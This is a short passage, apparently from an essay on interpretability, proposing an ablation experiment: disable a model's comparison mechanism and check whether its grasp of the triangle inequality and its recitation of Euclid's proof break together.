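The most useful experiment might be to disable the comparing mechanism in a model that has one. If the model could no longer tell which lengths make a triangle but still wrote out Euclid's proof perfectly, the proof would have been poor evidence that it could use the theorem. If it lost both abilities but could still do other mathematics as well as before, both would seem to depend on that mechanism, and the proof would have been better evidence than sceptics think.
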